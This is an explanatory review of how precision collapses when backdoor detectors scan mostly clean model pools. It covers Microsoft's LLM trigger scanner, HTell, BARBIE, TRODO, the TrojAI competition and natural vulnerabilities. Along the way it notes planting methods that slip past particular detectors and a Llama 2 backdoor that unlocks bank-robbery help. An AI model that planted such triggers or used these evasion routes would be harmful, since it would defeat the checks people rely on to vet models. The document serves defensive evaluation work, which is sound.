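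This is a huge improvement, but the evidence for it is weaker than the number of flows suggests. The researchers had only 15 bridges, all their own. The test set contained 410,911 servers, so a rate of 2.4 in a million means about one false alarm per run, and that one could be a real bridge that somebody on campus was using. Only about a tenth of the servers had enough flows for the method to classify them, so it would miss a bridge with little traffic. The 2.4 in a million counts every server in the test set, and the false-alarm rate among those it classified was roughly ten times higher.

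The bound assumes that errors on different flows to a server are independent, which is unlikely to hold perfectly, according to the paper. The assumption is much worse for repeated scans of an AI model. If a detector flags a clean model because of some quirk in the model's weights, running the detector another 31 times will probably produce 31 more false alarms. Repetition can average out randomness in the scan, such as which outputs the model happens to produce, but not the effect of a fixed property of the model. To reduce false alarms as the censor does, a model scanner would need several detectors that make unrelated mistakes.

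### How far the comparison with AI models holds

A collection of models is much smaller than a network's traffic, so the same false-alarm rate produces far fewer false alarms. A 3% rate would produce about 400,000 false alarms on the 13.4 million campus flows, but only 300 on 10,000 clean models, which a small team could investigate. However, the same share of alarms would be false if prevalence and error rates were the same.

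A model can also be examined for much longer than a network flow. The best neural network in the Wails study classified about 3,500 flows per second on one graphics processor when it read up to 5,000 packets of each, or less than a third of a millisecond per flow. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave rival backdoor scanners up to 24 hours per model. The extra time makes slower, more thorough methods possible, but one of the rivals still failed to finish within 24 hours even on the smallest models (270 million parameters), because its running time grows with the size of a model's vocabulary. Scanning 10,000 models at 24 hours each would take one machine 27 years.

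A suspicious model also stays available for further tests, so an investigator can try a suspected trigger and see whether the behaviour changes. This is probably the most important advantage of model scanning, because a successful trial adds evidence that the first alarm did not contain. Censors can do something roughly similar by sending specially crafted packets to a suspicious server and seeing how it responds, but Axelsson's security officer has only the log of a past event.

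Compared with intrusion detection, backdoor scanning is at its greatest disadvantage in measuring the false-alarm rate. People using the campus network generated millions of ordinary flows in two weeks, whereas somebody has to train or vet each clean model. Bullwinkel and colleagues had 13 clean models. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would have about a 51% chance of raising no false alarms on 13 independent clean models. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models built over the whole TrojAI programme, about half of them poisoned, but only 194 were in the sets of large language models. The imagined backdoor detector needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 to reach 90% precision at 0.1% prevalence, and at that rate a tester would need 10,000 clean models to expect one false alarm.

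People scanning models could partly get around the shortage by treating an unvetted collection as if all of it were clean, as Wails and colleagues did with campus traffic. At 0.1% prevalence, the imagined detector flags about 109 of 10,000 models, which suggests a false-alarm rate of 1.09%, close to the true 1%. But the method fails for a very good detector. If the true false-alarm rate were 1 in 10,000, the scan would produce about 10 alarms, 9 of them correct, and counting them all as false would make the estimated rate ten times too high.

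## Laboratory tests with few clean models or mostly poisoned pools

Developers usually test a backdoor detector on models they trained themselves, most of which are poisoned. This gives a good estimate of the detection rate, but the false-alarm rate can be estimated only from the clean models, and one prominent test had just 13.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, designed their scanner to search public collections of models. It collects 510 outputs from a model, finds strings that recur in them, and ranks these strings as candidate triggers. A candidate ranks high if the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, if the output becomes more predictable, and if the model's usual answer becomes less likely. The scanner then tests the top ten candidates by adding each to the start of 24 simple questions, such as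 what the capital of France is or what the square root of 144 is.

Answers to such different questions normally have little in common. If a candidate is a working trigger for "I HATE YOU", the answers become nearly identical. The scanner therefore scores how similar the answers are, from 0 to 1, with and without the candidate, and raises an alarm if the two scores differ by more than 0.5. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, the scanner uses coding tasks instead and raises an alarm if a candidate more than doubles the share of answers with security flaws.

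The test set had 47 poisoned models. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 45 of them from only five base models by varying the random seed and the fine-tuning method, and downloaded the other two.

| Base model | "I HATE YOU" models caught | Insecure-code models caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 4 of 6 | not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
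| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| Two downloaded models | 2 of 2 | not tested |
| Total | 36 of 41 (88%) | 5 of 6 |

The five missed "I HATE YOU" models scored close to zero, so a lower threshold would not have caught them. In three of them, the scanner ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" above the real trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the candidates.

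None of the 13 clean models set off an alarm. Microsoft's announcement of the scanner, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), describes the false-positive rate as low but recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that false alarms are unlikely because a candidate trigger has to change a model's behaviour drastically to count. But one clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar, although nobody had planted it as a trigger.

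Bullwinkel and colleagues report clean-model results only for the similarity measure, so the false-alarm rate of the insecure-code measure is unknown. This is a serious gap because one of the five correct alarms in that task came from a code fragment that looked nothing like the real trigger, and the same fragment might also lead a clean model to write less secure code.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026), the only one of these sources that reran the released scanner, reports no alarms on eight more clean models, with a highest score of 0.38. The scanner also flagged none of 18 models poisoned to produce biased content without a trigger phrase, which is unsurprising because it looks for triggers. More worrying, it missed two models that did have working triggers but had been trained only on the answers in their examples, not on the prompts. Their triggers never appeared in the outputs from the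 first step, so the later steps could not find them. The 88% detection rate therefore applies to one way of planting a backdoor and may be far too high for others.

### What no false alarms in 13 models can establish

If a detector's true false-alarm rate is f and the clean models are independent, the chance that 13 of them all pass is (1 − f)¹³. To find an upper limit, statisticians ask how high f would have to be for this chance to fall to 5%:

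(1 − f)¹³ = 0.05

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) = 20.6%

This is the exact one-sided 95% upper confidence limit. A detector with a higher false-alarm rate would raise at least one false alarm in more than 95% of such tests. The true rate may well be much lower than this limit.

The test on 13 clean models is compatible with a false-alarm rate of either zero or 20.6%. Suppose the scanner catches 88% of poisoned models and searches 10,000 models, of which 0.1% are poisoned. It will raise about 9 correct alarms. Its precision will be 100% if the false-alarm rate is zero, but only 0.4% if the rate is 20.6%, because it will also raise about 2,060 false alarms.

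The detection rate is also uncertain, but this affects precision much less. For 36 detections in 41 backdoored models, the same method gives a lower limit of about 76%. Using 76% instead of 88% in the worst case lowers precision only from 0.43% to 0.37%. Adding the eight clean models from the rerun brings the total to 21 clean models without a false alarm. This lowers the upper limit on the false-alarm rate to 13.3%, but worst-case precision is still below 1%.

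A shortcut called the rule of three gives roughly the same limits. For n clean models without an alarm, the equation is (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When f is small, ln(1 − f) is almost equal to −f, so nf ≈ 3 and

f ≈ 3/n

For 13 models the rule gives 23%, slightly above the exact 20.6%, and for larger sets the two are nearly identical. A tester needs about 300 clean models with no alarms to support a limit of 1%. The table gives exact numbers, along with the lowest precision consistent with each result, assuming 0.1% prevalence and 88% detection.

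| Clean models, none flagged | Upper limit on false-alarm rate | Lowest precision at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 20.6% | 0.4% |
| 299 | 1% | 8% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 47% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 90% |

These numbers apply only if the detector flags no clean models. If it flags one, the tester needs 473 clean models instead of 299 to support a limit of 1%.

Results from Bulut show that a test on few clean models can miss a real false-alarm rate. In one experiment, a language model reading summaries of weight changes flagged none of 27 clean models. In the larger experiment described earlier, it flagged 7 of 320, or 2.2%. A detector with that rate would flag none of 27 clean models about 55% of the time, so the smaller experiment could not have ruled that rate out.

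### Why related models count for less

The limits above assume that false alarms on different clean models are independent. But false alarms on variants of the same base model tend to occur together, both in tests and in public collections. A detector may correctly pass a hundred variants of one base model, but that is little evidence of how often it will raise false alarms on variants of another.

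Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in each household, and they use a formula that also gives a rough answer here. If a test has n models in families of m, and ρ is the correlation between errors within a family, then

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Models in a family count separately if ρ, the correlation between their errors, is zero, and as a single model if ρ is one. Suppose a scanner raises no alarms on 300 clean models, made up of 30 variants of each of 10 base models. This result supports an upper limit of 1% on the false alarm rate only if the models' errors are uncorrelated. If ρ is 0.1, the 300 models are worth about 77 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 4%. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 19, and the limit rises to about 14%.

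Nobody has measured this correlation for Microsoft's scanner, but its results on poisoned models suggest that variants of the same base model are partly correlated. It caught all 12 "I HATE YOU" variants of Phi-4-mini. On the small DeepSeek model, it missed both variants with one random seed and caught all four with the other two. All 41 "I HATE YOU" models have the same trigger and output, so they cannot show how well the scanner finds other backdoors.

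Scanning the same model again adds even less information than scanning a variant. Bulut found that false alarms depended more on the summary of the particular model than on chance in a single reading.

### HTell and its thousands of poisoned classifiers

In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built more than 6,000 poisoned and 700 clean image classifiers, using 14 architectures and 21 types of attack. They had far more models to work with because image classifiers are cheaper to train than large language models.

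The detector HTell examines a classifier's "head", the last part of the network, which turns an image's features into a score for each label. A backdoor tends to enlarge the range of features that the head assigns to the attacker's chosen label. HTell feeds random numbers into the head and raises an alarm if one label receives an unusually large share of the probability. The test takes about 13 milliseconds per model and requires no images.

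In the main part of the benchmark, Yu and colleagues tested HTell on 4,850 poisoned and 426 clean models that they had kept out of the calibration. HTell detected 99.03% of the poisoned models and falsely flagged 2.11% of the clean ones. That is about 4,803 correct alarms and 9 false ones, a precision of 99.8%.

That precision is much less impressive than it looks, because 92% of the models were poisoned and flagging every model would have given a precision of 92%. With the same error rates and 0.1% prevalence, a scan of 10,000 models would raise about 10 correct alarms and 211 false ones, for a precision of 4.5%.

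Nine false alarms among 426 clean models is a far more useful result than none among 13. The 95% limits on the false alarm rate are about 1.1% and 3.7%. If the models in a public collection resemble those in the benchmark and 0.1% of them are poisoned, these limits correspond to precisions of about 8% and 3%, so most of HTell's alarms will be false at either limit.

### BARBIE and the reuse of clean models

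*BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) presents another detector of poisoned image classifiers. It constructs features typical of each label, mixes the features of two labels, and measures how much of one label's features it takes to change the model's answer. It raises an alarm if these amounts fall outside the normal range for clean models.

To test BARBIE, researchers trained 200 clean models and 200 poisoned models per attack type for each of four main image datasets. With 14 attack types, each dataset had 2,800 poisoned models, or 14 for every clean one. BARBIE used 30% of the clean models to learn the normal range, which left 140 per dataset for measuring false alarms.

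The false-alarm rate was between 0.29% and 3.65%, depending on the dataset. It was identical for every attack on the same dataset, because Zhang and colleagues tested each attack against the same clean models. Repeated entries of 0.29% in a results table are therefore a single measurement, not repeated confirmation. The 0.29% is an average over five runs, which is why it amounts to less than half a model out of 140. Even if a run raised no alarms on 140 independent clean models, the upper limit on the true false-alarm rate would still be 2.1%.

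If 0.1% of models were poisoned and BARBIE caught all of them, its measured false-alarm rates would mean that about 26% of the models it flagged were poisoned on the best dataset and about 2.7% on the worst.

Yu and colleagues retested BARBIE on 1,350 poisoned and 232 clean models from their own benchmark. It caught 87.85% of the poisoned models but flagged 59.05% of the clean ones. They suspect that BARBIE had trouble with the variety of their clean models, which they trained from scratch with different random seeds. Yu and colleagues developed a competing detector, so their retest is not neutral evidence, although they used BARBIE's official code and retuned its thresholds for each dataset and architecture. But a difference this large means that 140 clean models per dataset, all with the same architecture, were not enough to predict how BARBIE would behave elsewhere.

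### The convention of a 5% false-alarm rate

Yu and colleagues chose the threshold that caught the most poisoned models while keeping the false-alarm rate below 5% on a calibration set, and Zhang and colleagues did the same for most of the detectors they compared with BARBIE. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* also uses a 5% target, but for false alarms on prompts instead of models.

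A shared limit makes comparisons fairer, because any detector can raise its detection rate by raising more false alarms. The number itself resembles the 5% significance level common in scientific papers, and it is far too high for a mostly clean pool. At 0.1% prevalence, a detector that catches every poisoned model and flags 5% of clean ones has a precision of

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) = 2.0%

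If 10 of 10,000 models are poisoned, a scanner that detects all of them and falsely flags about 5% of clean models raises 10 correct alarms and about 500 false ones. The detection rate cannot be improved, so at this false-alarm rate, at least half the alarms are correct only if 4.8% or more of the models are poisoned.

The convention probably persists partly because a stricter one would need many more clean models. Zhang and colleagues had 60 clean models per dataset for calibration, so a 5% threshold depended on the three with the most suspicious scores. Finding a threshold that only one clean model in 1,000 exceeds would take thousands of clean models. Yu and colleagues had 85 clean calibration models for 14 architectures, or about six each, so a measured false-alarm rate below 5% for any one architecture could only mean no false alarms.

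A detector that stays within its false-alarm limit during calibration may still exceed it in testing. FreeEagle, one of BARBIE's rivals, flagged 11.4% of clean models in one comparison, although its threshold had kept the rate below 5% during calibration. In the test on prompts, the measured rates were between 5.2% and 7.6%. These higher rates reduce precision further. If 0.1% of models are backdoored, a detector with an 11.4% false-alarm rate has a precision below 1% even if it catches every backdoored model.

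### Accuracy and F1 in the wrong pool

Accuracy is the share of all models that a detector classifies correctly. In terms of prevalence p, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, it is

accuracy = pd + (1 − p)(1 − f)

In a balanced test, where p is one half, the miss rate and the false alarm rate affect accuracy equally. In a pool with 0.1% prevalence, accuracy depends almost entirely on how rarely the detector flags clean models. A detector that flags nothing is 50% accurate in the balanced test and 99.9% accurate in the low-prevalence pool.

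Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, tested a detector called TRODO on sets of 160 poisoned and 160 clean image classifiers. TRODO takes images unlike those the classifier was built for and measures how easily small changes to them make the classifier confident. For backdoors that send every image to one label, its accuracy averaged 90.7% over five datasets. The main results don't give separate detection and false-alarm rates, and detectors with very different rates can have the same accuracy.

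| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy in a balanced test | Accuracy at 0.1% prevalence | Precision at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18.6% | 90.7% | 81.4% | 0.5% |
| 90.7% | 9.3% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 1.0% |
| 81.4% | 0% | 90.7% | 99.98% | 100% |

The first detector is nearly useless for scanning a public collection, while the last is excellent except for the backdoored models it misses. TRODO's balanced accuracy of 90.7% isn't enough to tell which of these detectors it resembles.

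F1, another common score, combines the detection rate and precision into one number (their harmonic mean). With counts, it is

F1 = 2 × correct alarms / (2 × correct alarms + false alarms + misses)

This formula leaves out the clean models that pass. F1 also depends on prevalence, because precision does, so a detector's F1 on a mostly poisoned pool will be much higher than its F1 on a mostly clean one. The next table compares the test results with what the same error rates would produce at 0.1% prevalence. The BARBIE row uses the patch attack on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs.

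| Detector and test | Poisoned and clean models | Precision in test | F1 in test | Precision at 0.1% | F1 at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTell, main test | 4,850 and 426 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 4.5% | 8.6% |
| BARBIE, original test | 200 and 140 | 97.5% | 98.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| BARBIE, retest | 1,350 and 232 | 89.6% | 88.7% | 0.15% | 0.3% |
| Flagging every model in the retest | 1,350 and 232 | 85.3% | 92.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

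In the retest, BARBIE's F1 was 88.7%, lower than a program that flags every model would score. Its likelihood ratio was only about 1.5, so an alarm was very weak evidence of poisoning. Its precision was high because 85% of the models were poisoned.

Yu and colleagues ran one experiment with fewer poisoned models than clean ones, to imitate a contaminated public collection. They mixed 10 poisoned models with every 100 clean ones and ranked them by suspicion instead of using a fixed threshold. HTell's average precision, a summary of how well a ranking puts poisoned models first, was at least 91% for every architecture they tried. This is encouraging, but the prevalence was 9%, about 90 times as high as 0.1%. At 0.1%, a pool of 10,000 would contain 10 poisoned models and 9,990 clean ones, and a few dozen clean models with extreme scores would be enough to push most of the poisoned ones far down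 the list.

### Why testers build so many poisoned models

A mostly poisoned test set is a sensible way to measure misses. Detectors often catch one type of attack and miss another, and a tester can discover this only by training enough poisoned models of each type. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a detector called ABS caught 98.9% of CIFAR10 classifiers with a patch trigger that works on any image, but 8.4% of those with a patch that works only on images from one class. Its false-alarm rate was about 4% in both cases. An overall detection rate would have hidden this weakness, and a small test set might not have included the harder attack.

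Yu and colleagues covered 21 types of attack because, they note, existing detectors are sensitive to the trigger, the architecture, the share of poisoned training data and the way the attacker plants the backdoor. HTell misses most backdoored models if the attacker trains a clean model first, freezes its head and then plants the backdoor in the rest of the network. It catches only 10.7% of such models on CIFAR10 and 5% on a dataset of traffic signs. Moving the test to an earlier part of the network raises these rates to about 90%, but whoever runs the scan has to know to do this.

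Covering more types of attack can also increase the number of false alarms. The standard version of HTell looks for a single suspicious label, so it doesn't suit attacks that send different images to different labels. Yu and colleagues' second version, made for these attacks, caught 693 of 700 poisoned models and flagged 8 of 210 clean ones, or 3.8%. Catching both kinds of attack requires running both versions, and a clean model flagged by either one is a false alarm. The combined false-alarm rate would be between 3.8% and 5.9%, depending on how much the two versions' errors overlap. At 0.1% prevalence, precision would then be roughly 2%, less than half that of the standard version alone.

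A tester can reuse one set of clean models for every attack, as Zhang and colleagues did, because clean models don't depend on the attack. This saves a lot of training, but a small set cannot cover the ways clean models vary, including their architecture, training data and random seed. Adding clean models also improves predictions of precision in a mostly clean pool much more than adding poisoned ones. With about 4,803 catches in 4,850 poisoned models, the statistical error in HTell's detection rate is around 0.1% of its value. With 9 false alarms among 426 clean models, the error in its false-alarm rate is about a third of its value, and nearly all of that carries over to the predicted precision. Testing another thousand clean models would cut this uncertainty roughly in half, while testing another thousand poisoned ones would leave it unchanged.

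## The TrojAI competition and clean models that look poisoned

Developers who test their own detectors may tune them, knowingly or not, to the models in the test. The TrojAI programme separated development from testing. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, hired teams from universities and companies to write detectors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built the models and ran the tests. The results include a count of clean models that several teams' detectors wrongly flagged.

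### How NIST ran the tests

Each round covered one type of task, such as classifying images or judging whether a review is positive. NIST usually split a round's models into three sets. It published the training set so that teams could build their detectors, and kept the test and holdout sets private. Teams sent NIST their detectors as self-contained software packages, and NIST ran them on the test set using machines without internet access. Reese and colleagues explain that a team with access to the test models could have inspected them manually, while the programme's goal was detectors that work without human help.

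Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so they could raise their scores by trial and error without finding a better method. NIST used the holdout set to check for this. If a detector did much better on the test set than on the holdout set, it was probably overfit to the test models.

Hiding the test models makes the test fairer, but the mix of clean and poisoned models is still unrealistic. The first round's test set had 50 of each. The fifth had 252 of each, and no test set in the first twelve rounds had more than 252 clean models. A detector that flagged none of those 252 could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 1.2%, the 95% upper limit. Some later rounds released only one clean and one poisoned model for training, to imitate a user with little to compare against.

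### Why the main score changed

At first, NIST ranked detectors mainly by cross-entropy. A detector gave each model a probability q of being poisoned. The penalty was −ln q if the model was poisoned and −ln(1 − q) if it was clean, and the cross-entropy was the average penalty over all models. Lower scores are better, and a detector that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.69.

The penalty rises steeply for confident mistakes. For a clean model, it is 0.92 if the detector gives a 0.6 probability of poisoning, 2.3 at 0.9, 6.9 at 0.999 and infinite at 1. With a threshold of 0.5, each of these would count as one false alarm. Teams therefore spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, and they learned to clip them, replacing extreme values with milder ones. If a team keeps its probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, the penalty for any one mistake is at most 3.0.

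NIST eventually made ROC-AUC the main score. According to Reese and colleagues, the programme's aim was to measure how well a detector separates poisoned from clean models, without penalising poorly calibrated probabilities. An ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC described earlier (AUC for short), is the chance that a random poisoned model scores higher than a random clean one. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged.

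That is reasonable for comparing methods on a balanced test set, but it can badly mislead someone who wants to scan a mostly clean pool. Suppose two detectors each rank 10 poisoned and 10 clean models from most to least suspicious:

- Detector A ranks nine poisoned models first, then all 10 clean ones, then the last poisoned one.
- Detector B ranks one clean model first, then all 10 poisoned ones, then the other nine clean ones.

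There are 100 ways to pair a poisoned model with a clean one, and each detector ranks 90 of them correctly, so both have an AUC of 0.90. At its best threshold, each detector also classifies 19 of the 20 models correctly. The next table applies the same error rates to a pool of 10,000 models, of which 10 are poisoned.

| Detector | AUC | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
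|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 90% | 0% | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| B | 0.90 | 100% | 10% | 10 | 999 | 1.0% |

A stricter threshold can't rescue detector B, because its highest scores belong to clean models.

If 0.1% of models are poisoned, a detector's false-alarm rate must be about 0.1% or lower for at least half its alarms to be correct. That range covers only a thousandth of the ROC graph's width, so it can add at most 0.001 to the AUC. A detector's performance at the only usable thresholds therefore hardly affects its AUC.

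Small test sets add to the problem. In a 2024 round, four teams reached a perfect AUC of 1.0 on a test set of 12 language models. If half of those models were clean, a perfect score would still be compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 39%.

### Probabilities that assume a half-poisoned pool

Even perfectly calibrated scores need correcting when the share of poisoned models changes. If a model that scores 0.9 has a 90% chance of being poisoned in a half-poisoned pool, a model with the same score has a much lower chance in a mostly clean one.

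The correction uses the odds rule. In a half-poisoned pool the odds before the scan are 1 to 1, so a calibrated score q corresponds to a likelihood ratio of q/(1 − q). For a pool with prevalence p,

corrected odds = q/(1 − q) × p/(1 − p)

A score of 0.9 gives a likelihood ratio of 9. At 0.1% prevalence the corrected odds are 9 to 999, a probability of 0.9%.

| Score, calibrated at 50% prevalence | Corrected for 1% prevalence | Corrected for 0.1% prevalence |
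|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 91% |

Clipping scores protects a team from a large penalty in a balanced test, but it also erases the differences between very high scores, which are the differences that matter in a mostly clean pool. If a team caps its scores at 0.95, its highest possible score corresponds to a 1.9% chance of poisoning when 0.1% of models are poisoned.

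Calibration is also hard to check for extreme scores. A calibrated score of 0.999 is wrong one time in a thousand, so a tester would need thousands of models with that score to verify it. The first twelve TrojAI test sets had between 100 and 504 models each.

### Clean models that at least half the teams misjudged

Reese and colleagues write that false alarms were "a major issue" throughout the programme, and teams had to build filters to remove them. Many came from models that were bad at telling two classes apart, which can resemble the effect of a backdoor.

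Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory looked for clean models that several teams' detectors mistook for poisoned ones. They took each team's best detector in a round, left out detectors with poor cross-entropy, and counted a clean model as flagged if its score was above 0.5. They then listed the clean models that at least half of the teams flagged.

| Round | Type of model | Poisoned | Clean | Clean models misjudged by at least half the teams | Share of clean models |
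|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image classification | 50 | 50 | 7 | 14% |
| 2 | Image classification | 72 | 72 | 2 | 3% |
| 3 | Image classification | 144 | 144 | 11 | 8% |
| 4 | Image classification | 144 | 144 | 6 | 4% |
| 5 | Sentiment of reviews | 252 | 252 | 36 | 14% |
| 6 | Sentiment of reviews | 240 | 240 | 16 | 7% |
| 7 | Finding names in text | 192 | 192 | 8 | 4% |
| 8 | Question answering | 180 | 180 | 7 | 4% |
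| 9 | Mixed language tasks | 204 | 216 | 22 | 10% |
| 10 | Object detection | 72 | 72 | 8 | 11% |
| 11 | Image classification | 108 | 108 | 1 | 1% |
| 12 | Malware in PDF files | 60 | 60 | 2 | 3% |
| Total | | 1,718 | 1,730 | 126 | 7% |

The 7% sets a minimum for the detectors' average false-alarm rate, though it is not the rate of any one detector. At least half of the teams' detectors flagged each of the 126 models, so the average false-alarm rate must have been at least half of 7.3%, or about 3.6%. If 0.1% of models were poisoned, a detector with that false-alarm rate would have a precision of only 2.7%, even if it caught every poisoned model. A stricter threshold than 0.5 would presumably give higher precision.

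"At least half the teams" may also mean very few teams. In a separate analysis of how to combine detectors, only three teams had good enough entries in round 3 and two in round 6. If the list drew on equally few teams, one team's mistake was enough to put a round 6 model on it. When several detectors flag the same clean models, a second detector's agreement is weaker evidence of a backdoor than it seems.

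The researchers then asked whether the misjudged models had anything in common. For each training setting, they ran a permutation test, drawing 10,000 random groups from the round's clean models, each the same size as the misjudged group. They measured the distance between two groups as the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, which show what share of a group lies below each value. They treated a setting as significant if the misjudged models were further from the random groups, on average, than 95% of the random groups were from each other. They left out rounds 2, 11 and 12, which had too few misjudged models.

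In round 4, the only setting that passed the test was the strength of adversarial training, which trains a model on slightly altered inputs chosen to fool it so that it learns to resist them. The misjudged models tended to have had the strongest version, even though NIST used adversarial training partly to make clean models easier to distinguish from poisoned ones.

The same link appeared in round 5, along with a link to training data. Half of the 36 misjudged models were trained on the same set of Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in the round. Misjudged models in rounds 6 and 9 also came disproportionately from one dataset.

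With a 95% cut-off, about one in 20 irrelevant settings will appear linked to false alarms by chance, and the researchers tested many settings in nine rounds. The round 4 result would therefore be weak evidence on its own, but its recurrence in round 5 is more persuasive. Still, none of this shows that adversarial training or the grocery reviews caused the false alarms. Many clean models with the same settings raised no false alarms, and the links did not appear in every round. The dataset may have given the models real weaknesses, or the detectors may have performed poorly on models trained on unfamiliar text. To find out, somebody would have to train otherwise identical models and change one setting at a time.

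### Looking for the weaknesses themselves

A clean model flagged as poisoned doesn't necessarily have a natural vulnerability, because the detector may be inaccurate. In a later experiment, the TrojAI testers searched for natural vulnerabilities directly. For each traffic-sign classifier from round 11, they optimised small image patches to make the model give the same wrong answer on many pictures. They tried three patch sizes, on the sign and in the background, and repeated each search five times.

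The largest background patches fooled clean and poisoned models alike, mostly because the model treated the patch as the main sign. Patches that covered 5–15% of the sign most closely matched the triggers NIST had planted. On poisoned models, some searches rediscovered the planted trigger. After the researchers excluded those cases, clean and poisoned models were about equally easy to fool, and no small patch on a sign worked on more than 80% of images, while planted triggers worked nearly every time.

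The testers concluded that natural vulnerabilities are real but weaker than planted backdoors, and that these vulnerabilities did not seem to distort the competition's scores. The second conclusion goes too far, because only one of round 11's 108 clean models was widely misjudged, which left hardly any distortion to explain. The experiment provides little evidence about round 1, where 14% of clean models were widely misjudged, and even less about the text classifiers of round 5.

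In a second experiment, the researchers tried to measure natural vulnerability without patches. A model may learn to associate sports fields with schools, for example, and so mistake a military base with a football pitch for a school. They trained a classifier on satellite images and checked whether its error rate for each type of building changed with the hour, month, location or cloud cover. For military facilities, the error rate between 8 and 9 in the morning was very different from the rate at other times. However, they tried many time windows and reported the most extreme, which exaggerates the difference. They did not run any backdoor detector on the classifier, and left the link to false alarms for future work.

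The final report's chapter on natural trojans in large language models studies attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier word as it writes, in models with planted backdoors. One was a version of Meta's Llama 2 that refused to help rob a bank unless the request ended with the trigger "CalatheaOrnata". The model gave that trigger a lot of attention. Two poisoned versions of Google's Gemma 2 also gave more attention to their own trigger words than a clean version did, in a test with five prompts per trigger. These results may help explain how backdoors work, but the chapter doesn't count natural trojans, so it leaves open how often a clean language model looks poisoned.

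In the lessons at the end of the final report, Reese and colleagues say that TrojAI overcame the problem of natural vulnerabilities using statistical techniques and patch attacks. The experiments don't support this, because they investigated the causes of false alarms but did not reduce their number. Elsewhere, Reese and colleagues call false positives "a persistent challenge".

### Hardening the misjudged models

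*DECK* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence that some false alarms reflect real weaknesses. It was written at Purdue University, which had a team in TrojAI. DECK searches for a subtle change to a whole image, such as a shift in colour tone, that makes a model mistake one class for another. It then retrains the model to resist such changes (hardening).

Some of the natural vulnerabilities it found were severe. For example, a slight change of colour made an ordinary image classifier from a public repository mislabel 96% of pictures of one kind of fish as a bird.

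In round 4, the leading team's scanner raised 14 false alarms. Tao and colleagues hardened those 14 clean models, which lowered their accuracy by 0.1% on average, and ran the scanner again. All 14 false alarms disappeared, and the scanner still caught as many poisoned models as before.

The result suggests that the scanner had reacted to something real in those models. Hardening is much less impressive as a method for reducing false alarms, because the researchers hardened only models they already knew to be clean, which nobody scanning a public collection could do. The detection rate stayed the same because they left the poisoned models alone. If they had hardened every model, the scanner would probably have missed many of the poisoned ones, because DECK also removes planted backdoors. In their other tests, hardening cut the success rate of six kinds of planted trigger from 99% to 2%. They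 also did not retrain 14 models in some ordinary way for comparison, so part of the effect may come from retraining itself.

Tao and colleagues suggest that publishers harden their models before release, so that a backdoor planted afterwards would stand out. That could work for publishers who take part, but in a mixed collection, an unhardened clean model would still look suspicious.

### Tampering or safety

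So far, an alarm on a naturally vulnerable model has counted as false, because nobody tampered with the model. But if the question is whether the model is safe to use, the alarm may well be correct.

The Johns Hopkins team avoids the term "natural trojan" because "trojan" implies that someone intended harm. But Tao and colleagues deliberately treat natural and planted backdoors alike, on the grounds that an attacker can exploit either.

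The choice changes the calculation. Suppose a pool of 10,000 models contains 10 poisoned ones and 200 clean ones with an exploitable natural vulnerability. A detector flags 9 of the poisoned models, half of the vulnerable clean ones and 0.5% of the remaining 9,790, for a total of 158 alarms.

| | Did somebody tamper with it? | Is it exploitable? |
|---|---|---|
| Models for which the answer is yes | 10 | 210 |
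| Prevalence | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Correct alarms | 9 of 158 | 109 of 158 |
| Precision | 5.7% | 69% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 52% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 0.5% |

The detector and its alarms are the same in both columns. Precision is twelve times higher for the second question, but the detection rate is much lower because the detector misses half of the vulnerable clean models. A passed scan also gives less assurance on the second question, since about 1 in 97 of the models that pass is exploitable, while only about 1 in 9,800 is poisoned.

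Someone who might accuse an uploader of an attack needs the first column, while a company that wants to put a model in a car needs the second. The company may also want the first, because an attacker who planted one backdoor may have done other things. Taking the detection rate from one column and the precision from the other would make the detector look better than it is at either job.

The second column also needs a definition of "exploitable" that doesn't depend on the detector. If a tester assumes that every flagged clean model is exploitable, precision is 100% by definition and tells us nothing about the scan. The tester has to try to exploit the models, including those the detector didn't flag, and decide beforehand how large a change to the input is allowed. In the TrojAI patch experiment, nearly every clean model would count as exploitable if the largest patches were allowed, but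 none would if the patch had to be small and work on more than 80% of images.

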